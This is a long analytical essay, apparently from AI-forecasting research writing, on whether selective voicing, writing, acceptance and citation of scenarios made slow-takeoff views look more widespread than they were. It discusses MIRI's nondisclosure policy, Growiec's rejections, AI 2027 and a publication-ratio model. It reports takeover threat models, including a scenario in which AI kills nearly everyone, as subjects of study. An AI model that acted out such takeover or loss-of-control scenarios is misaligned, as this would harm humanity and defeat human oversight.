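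These are the impressions of three people, one of whom was on the losing side. Christiano may also have persuaded people because his arguments were good. But if beliefs do follow the published record, publication bias could have caused a real shift in opinion. An anonymous survey taken afterwards would then find a real majority expecting slow takeoff, without showing what caused it.

### Voicing it

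The forum commenter who doubted the shift in 2019 listed about a dozen reasons why a researcher might keep quiet about short timelines and a sharp discontinuity. Some were about reputation, since most people don't want to look like extremists and a hostile critic could quote the strangest part of an estimate to make the researcher look like a crackpot. Others were about the effect on the field. Frightening estimates might put off talented recruits, established AI researchers and donors, because people like working with optimists. They might also distress colleagues so much that they get less done, or lead listeners to explain the danger away.

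The commenter particularly stressed that researchers sound like frauds if they announce that the world may soon end in some weird way and then ask for a grant to prevent it. As evidence, the commenter cited a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni quoted an anonymous fellow of a leading AI association who called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for printing the comparison. The episode shows that voicing such views could bring public insults, but it is weak evidence about whether that risk kept researchers from publishing, since Bostrom had already published a book on the subject.

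The remaining reasons were about consequences in the wider world. Researchers explaining their short timelines might have to point to promising methods, which could help developers build dangerous AI sooner. If they convinced people in government or industry that AI was close, they might start a race. A researcher who sees no peers speaking up might also worry about the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful disclosure to come from whichever person in a group most underestimates the harm. Someone with little time to consult others might say nothing to be safe. Silence could then sustain itself, because each person would take the others' silence as a reason for caution.

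The commenter called all this speculation, and much of it is only loosely related to takeoff speed. The fear of giving developers hints is about timelines, and the fear of alarming people is about catastrophe, which Christiano's slow takeoff can also end in. Two of the reasons do seem to apply more to forecasts of a fast takeoff. A small lead is more likely to decide who controls the world if takeoff is fast, so a persuasive forecast of a fast takeoff gives governments and companies a stronger reason to race. A plea for money also sounds more self-serving from researchers who expect a fast takeoff, because their view implies that today's small group of safety researchers will have to do most of the safety work.

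Another forum user wasn't convinced that people avoid saying terrifying things, and thought they were more likely to exaggerate risks. The user guessed that AI safety researchers consider it "cool" to say something unpopular or scary, as long as the reasoning isn't obviously bad, because the rationality community was partly built on doing so. Much of AI safety grew out of this community, a network of people, many of them on LessWrong. The commenter replied that they had no idea how strong this effect was among AI safety researchers, and that not all of them belonged to the community.

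Neither side had data, but both could be right about different people. A MIRI researcher in 2019 might have gained colleagues' respect by forecasting a fast takeoff, while a young university lecturer with the same view might have lost respect. If so, the published record would over-represent people close to MIRI among those who expected a fast takeoff, making the view seem more confined to one circle than it was.

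Interviews that Field and colleagues held in 2025 give some support to the point about universities. One PhD student said that raising an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the idea circulated freely in Silicon Valley. A research scientist at a leading AI company, contrasting universities with the company, said that in academia you can't talk about such things or you will "lose funding or something". Field and colleagues don't report that any participant lost a grant over the subject.

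In private, 23 of the same 25 participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, or at least speculating about one. The other two, both academics, disliked the term itself. The interviewers had promised anonymity, which may explain the openness.

But Christiano also expects an intelligence explosion, so an academic who fears ridicule for mentioning self-improving AI would have almost as much reason to fear defending Christiano's forecast. The reports from universities are therefore anecdotal evidence that academics are reluctant to discuss the subject, and it is still a conjecture that this reluctance suppresses the fast view in particular.

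### Writing it up

#### The rebuttals that nobody wrote

The best evidence of missing fast-takeoff material comes from people who said they meant to write it. In the 2019 discussion of rebuttals, a MIRI staff member said that MIRI's researchers were the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff and hadn't had time for a thorough response. The staff member warned readers not to take this as agreement with Christiano, or as a sign that the disagreement didn't matter. The response was delayed because the researchers had other things to do and their views had many parts to explain.

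Another participant mentioned that Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had both said they would like to write rebuttals. Yudkowsky (2021) eventually replied, but only when asked. The person who thought Christiano had won by default had also considered writing a point-by-point response but never did, even after several people posted questions asking for one.

People raised objections during those years, but in places where few would look for them. MIRI had posted short remarks by Yudkowsky and by Nate Soares, who led the institute. Soares said that "discontinuity" usually misdescribed his position. He expected some new systems to start on much steeper curves than existing ones, and thought one might sometimes "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon". A reading group had discussed Christiano's essay when it came out, and the group's objections survived as slides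 and a recorded talk. At least some of the people who expected a fast takeoff were willing to say so publicly, though they hadn't turned their views into an essay that others could cite. This counts against the idea that they were hiding those views.

Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, seems to have contributed the longest answer in the discussion, and opened it with an apology. Gloor was reluctant to reply without having thought about takeoff for as long as the main proponents of fast takeoff, and asked readers who found the answer unconvincing not to move further against that view. A weak defence can damage the view it defends, a drawback of writing that the 2019 commenter's list left out. People who hold a minority view may therefore leave its defence to its best-known advocates, who are often busy.

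It is harder to say whether people with the slow view found writing any easier. Christiano was busy too, and he posted his essay on an informal blog. He may have cared more about this disagreement. In a later exchange, someone deciding whether to write about takeoff asked another researcher for advice. The researcher replied that the topic seemed important but wasn't obviously the most important thing for that person to work on. That answer would have equally discouraged a supporter of either view. But after Christiano published, only the fast side had an unanswered essay against it, so being too busy to write hurt that side more.

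#### Whether a fast takeoff is harder to describe

A slow-takeoff scenario begins in a world like the present, so a writer can describe its early years by extending familiar trends. One researcher who expected a slow takeoff said it was harder to tell a concrete story about the most accelerated period, because the world, or at least the AI companies, would have changed so much by then. More of a fast-takeoff scenario takes place in that period.

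An author who expects a jump also has to explain what would cause it. If the jump depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the author can't describe it, and the scenario looks vague at its most important point. An author who thinks they know the idea has a reason not to publish it, because doing so could make the jump happen sooner.

Christiano had asked for a standard example of a key insight that made an impossible problem solvable. When the reading group discussed his essay, its presenter suggested matrix multiplication, where he said four successive insights had cut a computation from a decade to a second. A reader replied that Strassen's algorithm, the famous improvement on the textbook method, is slower than that method for most matrices of reasonable size, and that even decades later the gains are fairly small. One bad example doesn't refute the general argument, but an author who expects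 this kind of correction might well prefer to stay abstract.

On the other hand, a fast takeoff needs less description in some ways. In Yudkowsky's scenario the world looks roughly normal until one system takes over, so the author doesn't have to describe years of changing labour markets, elections and arms races. People had been telling the fast-takeoff story for a decade before Christiano's essay. A modern version may be harder to write. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had never fully set out how takeoff would go, given what people have since learned about machine learning. That is an anecdote about one author, and the wider claim that fast scenarios are harder to write is a conjecture.

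#### MIRI's decision to stop publishing by default

MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), published nine months after Christiano's essay, announced that the institute would keep most of its research results internal. MIRI would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Its *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy applied to its research overall.

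MIRI's main research aim at the time was what it called deconfusion, which meant working out how to think clearly about AI systems that pursue goals. It couldn't tell in advance whether this would help people build more powerful AI. MIRI said its results might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This helps engineers control errors but doesn't make computers faster, so research like it would be safe to publish. Or the results might resemble probability theory, which can't classify a photograph of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

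MIRI also had more ordinary reasons for the policy. Its researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Explaining half-finished ideas took time, and few people outside the institute seemed to benefit. MIRI adopted the policy even though it expected recruiting researchers, raising money and getting useful criticism to become harder.

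The policy is documented, and it covered MIRI, where the best-known defenders of fast takeoff worked. But it applied to research results, and arguments about takeoff speed don't obviously count as those. MIRI staff also kept discussing takeoff in public. The missing rebuttal had more to do with the priorities behind the policy than with secrecy. The staff member who explained the delay in 2019 mentioned that MIRI was trying to minimise the time its researchers spent on anything except research.

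MIRI's reasons also fit poorly with the list in the forum comment. MIRI didn't mention looking extreme, and it accepted losing donors, whereas the commenter imagined researchers staying silent to keep them. It did share the fear of helping developers, but thought this mattered less if timelines are short. If existing methods were already close to producing AGI, new theory would have little time to affect how companies built it. The commenter had suspected that people with short timelines would be the quietest, but by MIRI's reasoning, people with long timelines have more reason to withhold this sort of theory.

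Individual researchers make similar judgements without a formal policy. One alignment researcher described often deciding not to publish an interesting idea, reasoning that if it was right, the people building AGI would discover it anyway, and there would be time to discuss it then. Such decisions hold back technical explanations of how a takeoff could happen, but researchers can still publish forecasts that it will be fast.

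MIRI's silence eventually gave way to policy work and public outreach, a change that a comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed. Any effect of that silence on the published record should have been greatest from late 2018 to the early 2020s.

#### What companies let their staff publish

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish and post online around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The employee said that most of the reviewers' comments were about appearances, and that the review process affected which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper they won't be able to release.

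This kind of review affects both what researchers write and what gets accepted, and it could hide evidence that outsiders badly need. Staff at the leading companies would be the first to see AI speeding up AI research, and a company might want to hide that from competitors. But it isn't clear that the review would favour slow takeoff. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides. A paper that forecasts very rapid progress and enormous benefits might therefore get through more easily than one about a gradual loss of control.

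Restrictions that began around 2022 can't explain what the forum user saw in 2019. Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic both put their names to the 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, so the restrictions haven't stopped all company staff from addressing the subject publicly. But senior executives may have freedoms that junior researchers lack, so the paper doesn't show whether an ordinary employee could publish a fast-takeoff scenario.

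Lack of time might more directly discourage people who expect a fast takeoff from publishing. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who thinks AGI will take off within two years might feel there's no time to stand around writing. His point is more about short timelines than a short takeoff, though someone who expects both would have the least time. On the other hand, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014 that early work matters most in a fast takeoff. If so, people who consider one even moderately likely have good reason to spend their time describing it.

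### Getting it accepted

#### Seven rejections without review

Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics, has given the most detailed account of trying to publish in this area. *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* (Growiec, 2025) describes what happened to a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner on existential risk and economic growth under transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Growiec says that audiences at conferences and seminars were interested and offered no real pushback, but seven journals rejected the paper without sending it to referees. The editors of one of them, *Futures*, which specialises in studies of the future, said the topic was outside its scope.

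When a journal finally sent the paper out for review, both referees said its probabilities of human extinction lacked factual support. Growiec replied that such probabilities can't come from data, because there are no past cases of humanity losing control of a superhuman AI and dying out. He also said his main argument didn't depend on any particular figure, since in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction would justify spending more on prevention. One referee found the paper's definition of AI alignment too abstract to put into practice. Another comment was that the paper's assumption that an AI takeover could never be reversed was too absolute.

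None of these objections is about the speed of takeoff. The objection about irreversibility comes closest, because an author who expected a slow takeoff might find it easier to answer, since people could have years to notice and correct a mistake. But people also lose control permanently in Christiano's gradual disasters, so a referee who disliked irreversible takeovers would presumably dislike those too.

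Growiec suspected that editors prefer empirical papers and find extinction frightening to think about. Both explanations apply to slow scenarios as well as fast ones. Suppose a journal rejects 90 percent of papers on transformative AI, whatever speed they assume. The published papers will then contain fast and slow scenarios in the same proportions as the submissions. If the journal instead rejects 90 percent of the fast scenarios and 80 percent of the slow ones, a submitted slow scenario is twice as likely to be published as a fast one. Growiec's experience fits either case, because it involves a single paper, with no similar paper that assumed a different speed to compare it with.

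His experience may also be unusually bad. A sympathetic commenter had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI after many rejections, and thought that publishing on how to survive a nuclear winter was even harder. That suggests editors dislike papers about catastrophe in general. Researchers who publish easily also have less reason to write a public post about it.

#### How slow is slow enough for an economist?

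Growiec's other comments come closer to describing a preference about takeoff speed. He wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. He also wrote that economists' mental models typically don't allow for any major disruption, "only slow and gradual effects".

This bias favours papers in which no takeoff happens at all, because the economists in question have in mind something far slower than a slow takeoff. Growiec quoted, as an example of a conservative forecast, an estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff requires world output to double within four years. A referee who is comfortable with the first forecast would probably find Christiano's view about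 as outlandish as Yudkowsky's.

A bias against the whole subject could still hold back fast-takeoff papers more than slow-takeoff ones if slow scenarios are easier to disguise. An economist who expects a slow takeoff could publish the early part of it as a model of automation with unusually high growth and never mention superintelligence, but one who expects little to happen until a single system takes over has no such early part to publish. Growiec's remark about small changes to existing models makes this advantage plausible, though nobody seems to have reported disguising a scenario this way.

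#### Universities and their neglect of the subject

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote earlier, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), that most discussion of an intelligence explosion had taken place outside universities. He suggested that academics might have resisted the subject because it seemed speculative. The resistance was not total, since his own paper appeared in an academic journal. Like Growiec, he described how academics treated the subject as a whole.

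Their attitude has since softened. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered research on existential risk from AI "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said safety had become an extremely popular topic among students. Field and colleagues note that ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. Researchers can now find an academic audience for machine-learning papers about AI systems that improve themselves, at least if the papers describe a working method, but they could still struggle to find one for speculative accounts of where such systems might lead.

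#### Why referees can't explain the shift of 2018 and 2019

Journals played little part in publishing the works that people cite as evidence of a shift. Christiano published his essay on his blog and AI Impacts put its study on its own website, so neither needed a referee's approval. Later, the foundation that employed Davidson published his report, and Forethought released its own papers. Yudkowsky could have posted a reply on LessWrong as soon as he finished it.

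Many safety researchers don't submit papers to academic venues, so referees can't have filtered out that work. When Krueger asked people outside universities in 2023 why they didn't submit, they told him that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

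Informal gatekeepers might matter more. Two researchers who criticised the methods of existential-risk research reported that some people in effective altruism had tried to stop them publishing, largely because the paper might offend funders. Their paper wasn't about takeoff speed, but the case shows that pressure can come from inside the community as well as from sceptical professors. It isn't obvious which view of takeoff would meet that pressure inside the community.

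A search found no explicit claim that slow-takeoff stories are easier to publish. The earliest similar complaint is the forum comment of November 2019, but it was about researchers who don't discuss their estimates and didn't mention editors or referees. Growiec's remarks six years later are closer in content, though he was contrasting small changes to existing models with radical new ones. Readers therefore seem to have inferred from these complaints that publishers prefer slow takeoff.

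### Being read and cited

How widely a published scenario is read also affects its influence. One LessWrong user had the impression that, mainly because of Christiano, gradual takeoff had gone from a minority position on the forum to a majority position, though not an overwhelming one. The user didn't know whether this was also true of alignment researchers. If the impression is right, a single essay had an enormous effect, and any advantage it had in attracting readers would matter more than how many papers each side wrote.

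Christiano's case for slow takeoff may be easier to cite than Yudkowsky's case for fast takeoff. Christiano's essay is a continuous argument with a test that fits in one sentence, while Yudkowsky's reply is a long, timestamped chat log. An author can cite the essay and expect people to read it, but readers may be less willing to work through the log. This is a guess, as nobody appears to have compared how often people read or cite the two.

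The researcher who had begun to assume continuous takeoff in most of their work would naturally cite Christiano for the assumption. A reader who found several of the resulting papers might count them as independent judgements that takeoff will be slow, when they would all reflect one person's decision to adopt a premise while waiting for a rebuttal.

Some replies to Christiano are hard to find because their authors didn't label them as replies. The person who never wrote the point-by-point response instead wrote a series of posts on related questions, and regarded them together as an indirect answer. One argument in the series was that growth in world output is the wrong thing to measure, because what matters is when people lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe, which could happen before output accelerates. Someone who searched only for defences of fast takeoff would probably miss the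 series and conclude that its author had stayed silent.

In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts expected people to state and publicise early dates for human-level AI more often than late ones. That claim is about timelines, not takeoff speed, but it suggests that a dramatic forecast can get more publicity than a cautious one.

A published defence of fast takeoff can be miscounted if it is classified by its abstract. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists the 2019 discussion of rebuttals among its publications under Lukas Gloor's name. The abstract in the listing is the original question, in which the person asking calls the arguments against fast takeoff forceful and reports losing confidence in the fast view. But Gloor seems to have written the long answer, which explained why those arguments weren't wholly convincing. Anyone who classified authors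 by their abstracts would record him as moving towards slow takeoff.

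## Checking for pressures that favour fast-takeoff scenarios

The obstacles to publishing fast-takeoff scenarios would matter less if people who expect a fast takeoff also had stronger reasons to publish. Suppose fear of ridicule halves the chance that such a researcher writes a scenario, but publishers are twice as likely to want one that ends in sudden disaster. The publication ratio would then be 1, and the published record would be accurate.

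### Why early dates get more publicity

AI Impacts gave several reasons to expect early forecasts of human-level AI to get more publicity than late ones. People tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. For example, a web search for "homeopathy works" returns more results than one for "homeopathy doesn't work". Someone who expects human-level AI within a decade therefore has more reason to speak up than someone with an ordinary opinion, although so does someone who expects it extremely late. People also worry more about events that seem close, and publishers probably prefer worrying claims. Finally, optimists about a field's progress are more likely to join it, so experts' forecasts may be too early even if all of them share their forecasts.

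The remaining reasons concern how people collect forecasts. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early version of MIRI's dataset of predictions recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a forecast and left out Kapor's. Later forecasts can also go missing without any mistake in the records. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century, only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collected dates from all ten books would find none after 2050.

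AI Impacts estimated the combined size of these effects by comparing public statements with surveys. Most of the effects should be weaker in surveys, because people answer anonymously and with little effort, and usually agree to take part before they see the questions. The median dates from surveys were later by less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate". That comparison misses the optimism of people who join the field, which affects surveys too. It also relies on the assumption that publicity explains the whole gap, although people who make public forecasts may differ from survey respondents in other ways.

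### From dates to takeoff speed

A bias towards early dates favours fast-takeoff views only if people who expect early dates also tend to expect a fast takeoff. Someone who expects a one-week takeoff in 2070 holds an extreme view about speed but gives publishers no urgent date.

Suppose half of all researchers have short timelines, and 60 percent of those expect a fast takeoff, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Overall, 45 percent expect a fast takeoff. If people with short timelines are twice as likely to publish, 50 percent of published authors will expect one. The publication ratio would be about 0.82, so even a twofold publication bias toward short timelines would only slightly exaggerate support for a fast takeoff.

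People's habit of stating surprising beliefs may have led to more writing in favour of slow takeoff in 2018. Christiano thought then that much of the safety community expected a fast takeoff, so he had a disagreement to write about, while people who held the usual view had little to add. If slow takeoff later became the usual view, the same habit would encourage people to write about fast takeoff. Published opinion would then swing further than private opinion in both directions. This is conjecture, but it could explain part of the apparent shift even if nobody was afraid to speak.

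People who expect no takeoff have no takeoff scenario to write, which is a counterpart to the example of books about 2050. Their absence makes a takeoff of any kind look more widely expected than it is, but it doesn't favour the fast view over the slow one.

### Taylor's argument about incentives

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued more harshly in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that people gain money and attention by saying powerful AI is close. She said fear of spreading dangerous information lets them avoid explaining their reasons, so outsiders can't check the claim. As evidence that the pressure was having large effects, she cited a survey in which 73 percent of technology executives expected AI at human level or beyond within ten years.

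One reader objected that someone could write an equally convincing essay about the pressures towards long timelines, and that Taylor hadn't weighed the two against each other. Taylor replied that she couldn't have written such an essay. The same reader said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so the motives of technology companies were irrelevant. Someone else answered that nonprofits and universities sell advice, and a technology with great risks makes their advice more valuable.

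Another commenter thought that long timelines were instead the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. The commenter believed many researchers feared another "AI winter", a collapse in funding after inflated promises, and regarded long timelines as more scientifically respectable.

The secrecy that protects weak claims from criticism also hides any strong arguments for short timelines. Taylor said she would have written a very different post, or none, if she had found the technical case for short timelines convincing. A reader pointed out that this would leave sceptics free to argue in public while believers kept quiet, since explaining why AI is close might help somebody build it. A participant suggested that people could at least publish their predicted dates and say how much of the forecast rested on reasons they wouldn't share.

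Six years later, one participant in the discussion wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that the "AI boosters" had been right in 2019 about how much room it had to grow. A person can have a financial motive for saying something true. But Taylor's argument is about who speaks, so it could be right even if the boosters' forecasts were good.

Extending this argument to takeoff speed would require showing that funders pay more for fast-takeoff forecasts in particular. Researchers who expect a fast takeoff can make a more urgent pitch to donors, but the pitch can also sound self-interested, as the 2019 forum commenter feared, so its net effect is unclear.

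### Writing about the case where early work matters

The argument that early safety work matters most in a fast takeoff gives authors a reason to write about one even if they think it unlikely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord based it partly on what they called nearsightedness. Nobody knows what form advanced AI will take, so today's safety work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to see the real systems and design their work around them, whereas in a fast one society would have to rely on the safety work it already had.

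They thought technical researchers could reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but people setting overall strategy should not, because their decisions might change how likely one is. They also worried that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it. This reasoning encourages technical work that assumes a fast takeoff, but it also gives authors a reason to be careful about publicising that possibility.

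Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a recent example of this choice in Filan's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). His median estimate for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was two years, but he gave about a 20 percent chance that it would take more than ten. He called slower takeoffs plausible, but harder to analyse and less pressing, "because we can do stuff about them later". Anyone who inferred his beliefs from the scenario would miss that 20 percent chance. His remark that slow takeoffs are harder to analyse counts against the idea that fast ones are harder to write about.

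### AI 2027 as a test case

In *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025, AI systems that can do all the coding for AI research arrive in March 2027 and speed up the development of their successors. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the takeoff into four milestones in the supporting forecast, *Takeoff Forecast*. For each milestone, they estimate how long people would need to reach the next one without help from AI, and how much AI at that level would speed up research on AI software.

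| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 | 250 times |
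| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

More than a century of human research therefore fits into about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland were much less certain than the story suggests. Their 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, and they said the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

By Bostrom's definition, a takeoff of about a year is moderate, and progress in the story accelerates rapidly through many steps, without a single jump. But most of that progress happens inside companies before AI is used much more widely than it was in 2025, and robots begin to transform industry only in 2028, after superintelligence. The story would therefore very probably fail Christiano's test, and it counts as a fast takeoff in the sense that matters for preparation. In the ending the team thought more likely,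 the United States and China keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the leading company slows down long enough to make its AI safe.

#### How it reached its readers

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027* on their own website, so the scenario needed no editor's approval. The work took more than a year. They credit more than a dozen tabletop exercises, which had hundreds of participants, and thank Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, for rewriting the text "in an engaging style".

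Kokotajlo had attempted something similar in 2021. He meant to write predictions up to AGI and beyond, but by his own account he "chickened out" and published only the part up to 2026. Authors have rarely admitted leaving the takeoff out of a published scenario. He didn't say whether he feared ridicule or found the rest too hard to predict.

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. An encyclopedia article, *AI Futures Project*, says that US Vice President J. D. Vance reportedly read the scenario. Lifland told Filan that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Interest was weaker in China, where many posts about the scenario drew few views or comments.

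Lifland also thought the title had led many readers to focus on the date. Much of the best-known criticism focused on it too. Peter Johnson showed that the team's timelines model relied on a trend so steep that it would reach AGI within a few years even from a starting point as low as "a sloth with an abacus". The pseudonymous blogger titotal also criticised the timelines models, and Lifland accepted some points in both critiques. These objections don't show whether readers found a one-year takeoff plausible.

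Steve Newman's objection did concern takeoff. He argued that the forecast goes against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when some of its parts can't. If 5 percent of the work could not go any faster, research as a whole could go at most 20 times as fast, and a century of progress would take at least five years. AI Futures Project endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that AI better than the best human researchers would leave no task that only people can do. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow everything down, and thought the main question was whether much better judgement about which experiments to run could make up for it.

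#### Why a single story tends to run fast

The scenario format may favour fast timelines. AI Futures Project said that its most likely timeline was shorter than its median one, partly because of shocks. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have an independent 30 percent chance of happening. An author who includes only likely events will leave out all three, even though there is a 66 percent chance that at least one occurs. Each would probably delay AI, so the resulting scenario is faster than the author expects.

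The dates in *AI 2027* fit this explanation. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, part of the supporting research, gives three overall forecasts for the first milestone, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. In the story, the milestone arrives in 2027. The story's takeoff is also about four months shorter than the median in the table above.

Leaving out unlikely events can also make a story too tame. In Lifland's example, something very strange with a 3 percent chance of happening each month has a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years, but an author who considered each month separately would never include it. Some such events could speed AI up. But the delays the team named seem easier to identify than the surprises that would accelerate AI, so on balance the format probably favours faster scenarios.

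According to Lifland, the team also made few revisions in response to later forecasts, because making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team tried to write an ending with a pause long enough to make safety much more certain, but struggled to make the international politics believable. Writers can therefore drop a slower path during drafting even if nobody objects to it.

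#### Has the audience changed?

*AI 2027* shows that a fast scenario can now reach a very large audience. It doesn't show that journals have become more welcoming, because it reached that audience without one, and Growiec reported his seven rejections without review later the same year. It also doesn't show that readers prefer fast scenarios, because no slow scenario had the same authors, more than a year of work behind it and a popular blogger to rewrite it. A fair comparison would also have to include the fast scenarios that hardly anybody read.

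The team hoped that critics would respond with scenarios of their own. At least one did, describing a future in which a crash, a conflict over Taiwan and protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. But Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives appeared. Christiano's 2018 essay went years without a full reply from people who expected a fast takeoff. Since 2025, people who expect a slower takeoff have lacked a story as detailed or as widely read as *AI 2027*, so anyone who judged opinion by the best-known scenarios would now probably overestimate support for the fast view.

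The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, could mislead in the opposite way. In it, governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation and says superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. A reader who classified scenarios by their endings might count this one as evidence that the group had come to expect slower progress.

### Respectability and commercial motives

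The ICML workshop on recursive self-improvement planned for 2026 is only weak evidence that academics accept fast-takeoff forecasts. Machine-learning workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference, and a method that improves an AI system by a few percent each round would fit this workshop's topic just as well as a theory of sudden takeoff.

The same is true of Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, and of a guest essay in *The Economist* that June about how unprepared humanity is for one. If people can now mention an intelligence explosion without embarrassment, those who share Christiano's view have gained almost as much freedom to write as those who expect a fast takeoff.

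AI companies have obvious reasons to say that powerful AI is coming soon. It attracts investors and recruits, and makes customers afraid of falling behind. Their interest in takeoff speed is less simple, but a company that sells AI products would like people to believe that each year's systems will be more useful than the last, which fits a slow takeoff. If people instead expected AI to change little until one system suddenly overtook everyone, investors would see no revenue in the meantime and governments would have a reason to intervene. The most convenient message for such a company may be the combination of short timelines and a slow takeoff that Altman described in 2023.

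Anton Leicht, another critic of *AI 2027*, argued that companies can't keep attracting enough money for chips, energy and staff unless they deploy AI quickly and successfully. AI Futures Project replied that an intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for that long. It pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion without having made a product. Some investors will evidently fund a company for the prospect of a sudden advance, so companies don't always have a commercial reason to predict gradual progress.

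The AI Futures team also has a reputation to protect, and it is known for forecasting an early date, but it has revised its forecasts in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A group that only wanted attention would have had little reason to publish the later dates in the 2025 model.

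Kokotajlo also reported that some company researchers he respects expect automated AI research sooner than he does, and that they say so in private as well as in public. He gave this only a little weight, because many other researchers disagree. The private statements suggest that these researchers are sincere, but their employer's incentives can still affect who gets hired and which opinions colleagues encourage. Their forecast is also about when automation will begin, and a researcher who expects it soon may still expect the takeoff that follows to last for years.

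## Calculating how far selective publication could mislead

Nobody has measured the net effect of the pressures for and against publishing fast-takeoff scenarios, but we can calculate how strong that effect would have to be to mislead a reader. Any numbers below that don't come from a named study are invented for illustration, and are not estimates of what AI researchers believe or publish.

### From opinion to published scenarios

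Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and half expect a slow takeoff and half a fast one. Over a few years, 6 percent of the slow group and 2 percent of the fast group publish a scenario, so the publication ratio is 3. The field produces 30 slow scenarios and 10 fast ones, and a reader who counts them finds that 75 percent are slow.

In general, let p be the share of researchers who hold the slow view, and k the publication ratio. The odds of a slow scenario, meaning the number of slow scenarios for each fast one, are:

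odds = k × p / (1 − p)

With p at 50 percent and k at 3, the odds that a published scenario is slow are 3 to 1. The size of the field and its overall publication rate cancel out. If only 0.6 percent of the slow-takeoff group and 0.2 percent of the other group published, the reader would find four scenarios instead of 40, but would still expect three of the four to be slow.

To work backwards from publications to opinion, a reader divides the published odds by k. If 75 percent of published scenarios are slow, the possibilities include these:

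| Publication ratio (k) | Share of researchers who hold the slow view |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 9 | 25% |

So readers must assume that k is below 3 to conclude that most researchers hold the slow view. A 44 percent advantage for the slow view at each of the three stages, from voicing a view to getting it accepted, would raise k to about 3. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* uses "publication" for a similar chain of steps, which ends when someone includes a result in a combined analysis.

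A given ratio distorts apparent support most when opinion is fairly evenly divided. A k of 3 makes 50 percent support for the slow view look like 75 percent, but makes 90 percent support look like only about 96 percent.

Chance can matter as much as bias because so few people write scenarios. If a reader finds 12 scenarios and nine of them describe a slow takeoff, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying share of slow scenarios is 43 to 95 percent, before any correction for k.

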